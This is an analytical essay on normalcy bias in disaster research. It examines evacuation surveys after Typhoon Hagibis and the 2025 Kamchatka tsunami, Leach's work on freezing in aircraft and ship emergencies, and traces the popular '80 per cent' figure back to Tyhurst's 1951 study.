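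Researchers still use the concept of normalcy bias despite Yamori's criticism. *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents' Awareness* (Takemoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant barrier to protective action. Fujimi (2022) suggested in a public lecture at Kyoto University that people may also fail to flee because they know they are in danger but cannot feel it.

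### The 2019 typhoon as a test

The survey by Nakamura and colleagues after Typhoon Hagibis has findings that each side needs to explain. It received 144 replies from flooded districts of Nagano, where most people left in time, and 85 from Motomiya, where most did not.

| Answer given after the flood | Nagano | Motomiya |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the water reached home | 82% | 32% |
| Had never imagined their home would flood | 83% | 57% |
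| Had thought a flood possible, but not one so deep | 72% | 85% |
| Had been on guard because of earlier floods | 24% | 42% |
| Left late because of experience of floods such as that of 1986 | 9% | 21% |
| Left sooner because of the great floods of the past | 10% | 1% |

Nagano's percentages were higher for both of the first two answers. About 118 of the 144 respondents there left early, and about 119 had never imagined their home would flood, so at least 93 must have left early without ever having imagined a flood there. That is nearly four-fifths of those who left early.

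A defender of Hirose could reply that the comparison is between two towns, not between individuals. Within Motomiya, people who never imagined a flood may still have been the least likely to leave. In each town, about a third of those who did not leave early said the disaster had not seemed serious enough to require leaving early, which is the sort of answer Hirose would predict.

But the answers seem an unreliable record of what people believed beforehand. In Nagano, at least 78 of the 144 respondents must have agreed both that they had never imagined their home flooding and that they had thought a flood possible, though not one so deep. Both could be true if they had imagined water in the district but not in their own house. Or both answers may have expressed how shocked they were. That would fit Yamori's view, and people in Nagano, where the flood destroyed far more homes, had more reason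 to be shocked.

Past floods seem to have mattered in Nagano mainly because residents had organised in response to them. Markers in the district record water 3.3 and 5.3 metres deep in the flood of 1742, yet only 10 per cent said that the great floods had made them leave sooner. The residents' association had begun yearly drills after a flood in 1983. At four in the afternoon on the day of the typhoon, its officers met and telephoned the river office, which gave them hourly forecasts of the water level. They got the city to open a closer school as a shelter and issued what they called their own evacuation advisory to residents who would need help. At six, as the city issued its official advisory, they called on everyone to leave.

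This is close to what Yamori means by co-construction. The officers turned a river forecast into a shared understanding that it was time to leave. This is also compatible with Hirose's account, since he expects people to follow once someone acts first.

In Motomiya, 37 per cent of the people who left early, only about ten people, said they left partly to move the car to higher ground. A habit they had learned in milder floods happened to get them out.

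### Attempts to measure the bias

Asking people while the danger continues avoids some of these problems. Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, surveyed 710 Tokyo adults online during the pandemic. They concluded that the bias can occur in a long emergency as well as a sudden one. Respondents' perceptions of the virus's infectiousness, the risk in the outside world and their own safety were related to different responses. Their awareness of how to prevent infection and restrain their behaviour also predicted unrestrained behaviour two months later. Because the answers came before that behaviour, respondents could not have invented them to excuse it. But feeling safe is a bias only if the person is less safe than they feel, and a questionnaire about perceptions cannot show that without an estimate of each person's actual risk.

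Miyamura and Tanaka compared questionnaires completed in Hidaka, Hokkaido, just after the 2011 earthquake and in 2014. They concluded that normalcy bias had kept residents from preparing and that having people close to them reduced it. This explanation may be circular, because researchers who infer the bias from a lack of preparation cannot also use it to explain that lack.

A tsunami in July 2025 offered a better opportunity. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2025) reports that after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, it issued a tsunami advisory at 8:37 a.m. and raised it to a warning for much of the Pacific coast at 9:40. Hirose counts tsunamis among the disasters people can sense, but shaking in Japan was slight, and people on the coast could sense almost nothing before this one arrived. The agency's preliminary figures put the highest wave in Japan at 1.4 metres,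 at Kuji in Iwate Prefecture.

In *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, Ohtomo and Kimura surveyed 1,155 people who had been within 4 kilometres of the coast in the warning areas. Under the warning, 17 per cent evacuated, 41 per cent deliberately stayed where they were and another 41 per cent took no action. Many in the last group said it would probably be fine this time. Ohtomo and Kimura suggest optimistic bias and a preference for the status quo as explanations, and do not mention normalcy bias.

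Yamori's objection needs some adjustment here, because most people were fine, so the researchers could not have inferred a bias from a catastrophe. They seem to have judged inaction against the official warning. That standard is also questionable, since someone on a hill 3 kilometres inland had no reason to leave. People in all three groups commonly said they had thought it safer to stay where they were.

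Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, asked about location more directly. Of 283 respondents in the coastal city of Shingu, 18 per cent had evacuated. The rate was 31 per cent among those who believed they were inside the expected flood zone and 11 per cent among those who believed they were outside it. Official advisories, warnings and orders prompted 81 per cent of those who left. So residents considered where they were and did not simply dismiss the warning.

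More than two-thirds of those who thought they were in the flood zone still stayed. If normalcy bias affected people in Shingu, it should appear in this group. But about a fifth of them said they had given priority to gathering information, which is milling. Across all locations, 24 per cent of those who stayed cited work. The flood zone was also mapped for a tsunami of up to 14 metres, while the actual one was about half a metre. Hasegawa and Takabatake mention "normalization bias" only when they discuss people who went home too early, and they did not measure it. Their respondents were also recalling events from about three months before.

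Video does not rely on people's memories. Satō, Narita and colleagues (2025) used a live stream from Shirahama beach, south of Osaka, which happened to cover the first 17 minutes of the same tsunami advisory. They followed about 156 bathers and counted every ten seconds how many remained. The footage can show when people left and who moved first, but not what they thought the alarm meant.

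## How did negative panic and the "80 per cent" figure join the popular idea?

"Negative panic" means freezing or being passive in immediate danger instead of fleeing. It can affect people who understand the emergency, such as passengers who see that the cabin is on fire and still do not move. Popular accounts often treat it as normalcy bias, and add that 70 to 80 per cent of people react this way. The idea of negative panic comes mainly from research on accidents at sea and in the air, where people had seconds or minutes to get out. The percentage seems to be older, and its basis is much vaguer.

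### Freezing in aircraft and ships

The British psychologist John Leach (1994) divided a disaster into pre-impact, impact, recoil and aftermath periods in *Psychological Responses to a Disaster*, a chapter of *Survival Psychology*. Leach later placed freezing mostly in the impact and recoil periods. Misreading a flood warning belongs to the pre-impact period.

Aviation safety researchers had noticed freezing well before this book. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Johnson, who did safety research for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, kept finding accounts of people who had done nothing during shipwrecks and plane accidents. *How to Get Out Alive*, a TIME magazine article by the journalist Amanda Ripley (2005), describes how Johnson reproduced the effect in a laboratory. He put people under pressure to do basic but unfamiliar tasks, and about 45 per cent stopped moving or speaking for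 30 seconds or longer. This suggests that people can freeze without having misjudged a threat.

In *Safety in the Air* (1991), the human-factors consultant Mary Edwards wrote that people in an aircraft emergency were more likely to freeze than to panic, and that this tended to happen when people under great stress did not know what to do. The idea is therefore older than Leach's book, though Edwards called it "freezing". It is uncertain who first called it "negative panic", and that name may not predate the book.

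Edwards thought preparation made the difference. She cited a DC-10 that sucked seagulls into an engine during take-off, caught fire and began to break up. All 128 passengers were airline employees, and all but one had trained for emergencies. They got out in less than a minute, and nobody died.

The usual contrast is with Tenerife in 1977, where a KLM jet came out of the fog and sliced open a Pan Am 747 waiting to take off. According to Ripley, the people on the Pan Am plane had at least 60 seconds before fire engulfed it, but 326 of the 396 on board died. One survivor, Floy Heck, could not speak or move until her husband ordered her off. He had studied the safety diagram before the crash and pointed out the nearest exit to her. The comparison with the DC-10 is rough, since a collision also kills and injures people in their seats.

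### Why an unpractised escape can take too long

*Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004), Leach's best-known paper on the subject, draws on witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. Witnesses often mentioned victims who froze. Leach argues that thinking takes time, and a fast accident may not leave enough. Freezing then delays escape, which increases the danger, and the greater danger prolongs the delay.

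Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, proposed that time pressure inhibits the "supervisory attentional system", the part of the mind that takes over when habit is not enough. Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, applies the idea to parachutists who die because they never open their reserve parachute. They account for 11 per cent of parachuting deaths, and some had made hundreds of jumps. The explanation runs roughly like this:

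1. On a normal jump, familiar cues set off practised actions with little thought.
2. The main parachute fails. The jumper has learned how to open the reserve, but no cue in the air sets off that action automatically.
3. The jumper therefore has to retrieve the procedure deliberately and carry it out. This needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and handle whatever they are thinking about.
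4. Threat shrinks the capacity of working memory and may disrupt access to long-term memory. If the retrieval fails, the jumper does nothing.

Leach and a colleague gave novice and experienced parachutists a memory test shortly before a jump, after landing, and on a day without a jump. Both groups did worse before the jump, by the same amount. They recalled fewer words but produced no wrong ones, which Leach interprets as a sign that they were retrieving little from long-term memory. The experienced jumpers recovered fully after landing, while the novices still had some trouble storing words.

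If experience does not protect working memory before a jump, practice presumably helps by making working memory less necessary. But the test is only indirect evidence about freezing, because the parachutists were waiting for a planned jump, and recalling fewer words is very different from sitting still in a burning aircraft. *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a related study of only 14 Royal Air Force crew on a survival exercise, which found impaired attention, not paralysis.

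Training does not always prevent the problem either. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes an experiment that startled 18 airline pilots in a simulator as they came in to land. Five performed normally and six were slightly slow. The other seven did badly, either climbing away on impulse or reacting very late.

This research is probably also the source of the popular claim about "8 to 10 seconds". Ripley wrote in 2005 that even a calm brain needs that long to process "each novel piece of complex information", and that stress slows it further. She gave no source for the figure, but her explanation of the delay resembles the one in Leach's 2004 paper, which she quotes a little later, so Leach is a plausible origin. An archived Wikipedia article, *Normalcy bias*, whose references run to April 2014, cites Ripley but shortens the claim to 8 to 10 seconds for any "new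 information". That cannot be right, because drivers respond to new information much faster. Martin and colleagues put the time for processing a new stimulus at upwards of half a second. The longer figure makes sense only for working out what to do in a complicated, unfamiliar situation.

It certainly cannot explain why a family with two days' warning of a hurricane stays at home. The family has had time to think and, if normalcy bias is at work, has reached the wrong conclusion. A passenger who freezes may have reached the right conclusion, or none. Clearer warnings might persuade the family to leave but would do little for the passenger, who needs a rehearsed action or someone shouting an order.

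The two can still overlap. Martin and colleagues quote a definition of freezing from Leach's 2004 paper that allows for "a conscious disbelief that the phenomenon is actually occurring". Some people who freeze may therefore also be refusing to believe what they see, though a witness would have trouble telling.

### Stunned passengers and busy townspeople

Leach thinks complete inaction is too common to ignore, but Quarantelli thought passivity very rare. Dynes and Quarantelli accept that there is limited evidence for a "disaster syndrome", a dazed state that follows sudden, traumatic disasters and lasts minutes or hours. In one survey that sampled a whole stricken area, at most 14 per cent of respondents may have shown its early stages.

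They give more space to how much people did. After one tornado, the victims and people from the edge of the damaged area got at least two-thirds of the 927 casualties to hospital within four hours, with almost no help from formal agencies. In another study, 43 per cent of the men in the area the tornado hit searched for missing people in the first six hours, and 21 per cent took part in rescues.

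*Tornado in Worcester* (1956), by the anthropologist Anthony Wallace, provides much better evidence for the daze. It includes the account of a psychiatrist who reached the damaged streets early after a tornado struck Worcester, Massachusetts, on 9 June 1953. One man, asked whether anyone in his house was hurt, pointed to his dead wife and said that she was. Another, whose wife was badly injured, told the psychiatrist not to cover her with his good coat. Uninjured people agreed to help carry the wounded but then stood there or wandered off. Wallace concluded that for up to about half an hour, many survivors could give themselves and their families only minimal care.

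The daze lifted as help arrived. A fireman recalled people who just watched his engine go by, but when the crew asked for help with a thousand feet of hose, the hose went down the street faster than he had ever seen. Not everyone was dazed to begin with. The psychiatrist also met a young man who had jacked up a collapsed house to keep its weight off his mother. Wallace called the study exploratory and the data uneven.

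Much of the disagreement seems to come from timing. Someone who wanders about for 20 minutes and then spends the evening digging out neighbours is counted as an active survivor in a survey of the first six hours. On an aircraft that has to empty in 90 seconds, the same 20 minutes would be fatal. The setting also matters, because a tornado leaves people in their own street among neighbours, whereas passengers are usually among strangers in a place they have never had to escape from.

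It is still unclear how many people freeze, even on ships and aircraft. Inquiries and debriefings concentrate on fatal accidents, and investigators cannot interview the people who died about why they sat still. The cases that Leach cites have other possible explanations. The inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster found that many men apparently made no attempt to leave the accommodation block, but people may stay in such a place because they expect orders. When the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994, the survivor Paul Barney saw passengers who seemed unable to move. He got out by climbing a lattice of ceiling pipes as the ship rolled over, and some of the others may have seen no way up.

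Barney's story comes from Ben Sherwood's book *The Survivors Club*, which The Week excerpted as *They lived to tell the tale*. Sherwood also describes a 1991 collision at Los Angeles airport. A woman in the emergency-exit row froze, and another passenger had to push her out onto the wing. But ten passengers and a flight attendant died while trying to leave, lined up in the aisle less than eight feet from that exit.

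### How popular writers merged the ideas

In 1994, the year of Leach's book, an article by the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon in the *American Journal of Community Psychology* described two errors people make about disasters. Normalcy bias meant underestimating how likely a disaster is or how disruptive it will be, and "abnormalcy bias" meant underestimating how well victims can cope. Popular writers kept only normalcy bias. That was a loss, because assuming that most disaster victims are helpless may itself be abnormalcy bias.

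Ripley's 2005 article did most to combine the separate ideas. It opens with Elia Zedeño, who was on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center's north tower when the plane hit. She felt the building lurch and wanted someone to tell her that everything was all right. A colleague screamed at her to get out, and she walked in circles looking for things to take, including her book. Ripley then discusses disbelief and the slow processing of new information, and suggests that this might partly explain "the urge to stay put". She quotes the disaster researcher Michael Lindell on normalcy bias before turning to milling and freezing.

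Lindell's remark was milder than later writers' use of it. He told Ripley that "This can't possibly be happening to me" is the most reasonable first reaction because most people never experience a disaster. He saw the same tendency when officials ask whole populations to evacuate, but he did not say that it explains paralysis.

Ripley again separated delay from paralysis in her 2008 book, *The Unthinkable*, which has three phases: denial, deliberation and the decisive moment. She placed delay under denial and paralysis under the decisive moment. In her TIME article from the same year, *How to Survive A Disaster* (Ripley, 2008), she stressed that survival is not just luck. Sherwood's 2009 book also examined who survives and why. He added a memorable formula, the "Theory of 10-80-10", and credited the idea behind it to Leach.

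In the early 2010s the journalist David McRaney dropped the distinction that Ripley's book had kept. He wrote in *You Are Not So Smart* that normalcy bias appears whether people have days of warning or only seconds, and that first responders call it "negative panic". Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* (2013) went further and described milling as a delay that "masquerades" as a need for more information. By that account, people who ask a neighbour about an alarm show the bias even if the answer would change what they do.

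The archived Wikipedia article defines normalcy bias as a mental state that people enter when facing a disaster. It also explains the bias by saying that a motionless animal may survive an attack, which was Ripley's explanation for freezing. Survivalist and preparedness writers used the term for people who do not stock up or make plans, and one website applied it to Bible prophecy. Normalcy bias now appears in lists of biases that may distort judgements about the risk of human extinction.

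### Public use in Japan after 2011

Hirose's paperbacks had already brought the term to readers in Japan, and the 2011 tsunami gave public bodies a reason to use it. A September 2016 newsletter item from the Japanese Red Cross Society, *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness*, describes normalcy bias much as Hirose does, as part of the mind's "stabilizing function".

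The Red Cross groups very different cases under this heading. Some people heard the 2011 tsunami alert and assumed that the wave would not reach them. Others remembered an earlier tsunami from Chile that had not come far, which is closer to the dysfunction of experience. Climbers on Mount Ontake, where an eruption killed 58 people in 2014, stayed to take pictures. The Red Cross uses a separate concept, cognitive dissonance, to explain why householders put off strengthening their homes. They know they should prepare but find it costly, and they ease the conflict by telling themselves that no earthquake will come in their lifetime. The newsletter adds that 70 to 80 per cent of people in a disaster "get stunned", while only about 10 per cent act properly at once. It credits these figures to "disaster psychology".

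The newsletter recommends repeated drills to prevent late evacuation, so that people react before they think. Drills suit people who freeze, and could also help those who doubt warnings if they learn to leave whenever the alarm sounds. The newsletter advises householders to start small, with a water bottle or a bag of emergency gear.

The term was in news headlines by 2018 and still in research papers in 2026.

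### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The popular versions of the figure do not agree on the number or on what it counts.

| Source | Share of people | What they are supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ripley, 2005 | "The vast majority" | Do very little |
| Sherwood in The Week | About 80% | Become stunned and bewildered |
| Gizmodo, 2013 | About 70% | Show normalcy bias |
| Japanese Red Cross Society, 2016 | 70 to 80% | Become stunned and unsure how to respond |

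The claim that about 80 per cent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster now circulates online with a citation to the Gizmodo article, which gives 70 per cent. Gizmodo lists TIME among its sources. Ripley had written that 10 to 15 per cent of people stay calm and act efficiently, and that another 15 per cent or less "freak out". Subtracting both groups leaves at least 70 per cent, which is probably how Gizmodo arrived at its number. Ripley said only that these remaining people do very little, but Gizmodo described them as having normalcy bias.

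Ripley describes this majority by quoting Leach's 2004 paper, which calls them "stunned and bewildered". Sherwood also attributes these words to Leach. But the phrase goes back to the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who estimated in the 1950s that most disaster victims were stunned and bewildered. Their awareness was narrowed and they felt no conscious emotion, though their bodies showed signs of fear.

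Tyhurst's *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951) describes how people behaved in several acute disasters, in three overlapping phases: impact, recoil and a post-traumatic period. Leach's 1994 scheme uses the same three phases and adds one before impact. The shared phrase and phases make Tyhurst the likely source of the majority figure in popular accounts, though they do not prove that every later percentage came from him. None of the popular accounts names the disasters Tyhurst studied or gives the number of people he observed, so "80 per cent" sounds much more precise than is justified.

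Other writers take a much lower figure from the same literature. Martin and colleagues cite Leach's 2004 paper for the claim that 10 to 15 per cent of people typically show inaction or similar reactions when their lives are in danger. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019) accepts evidence that 15 per cent freeze, but treats the claim that survivors are generally helpless as a stronger one.

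Both figures could be roughly right if they measure different things. Floy Heck followed her husband off the plane "like a zombie", so a stunned person can still obey an order. A smaller group may be unable to move at all. But this does not fully reconcile Tyhurst with the sociologists, because the 14 per cent in Dynes and Quarantelli's example covers people who were merely dazed.

Whichever figure is more accurate, it describes people already struck by a disaster, so it doesn't measure how many people hear a flood warning and wrongly decide that the river won't flood.
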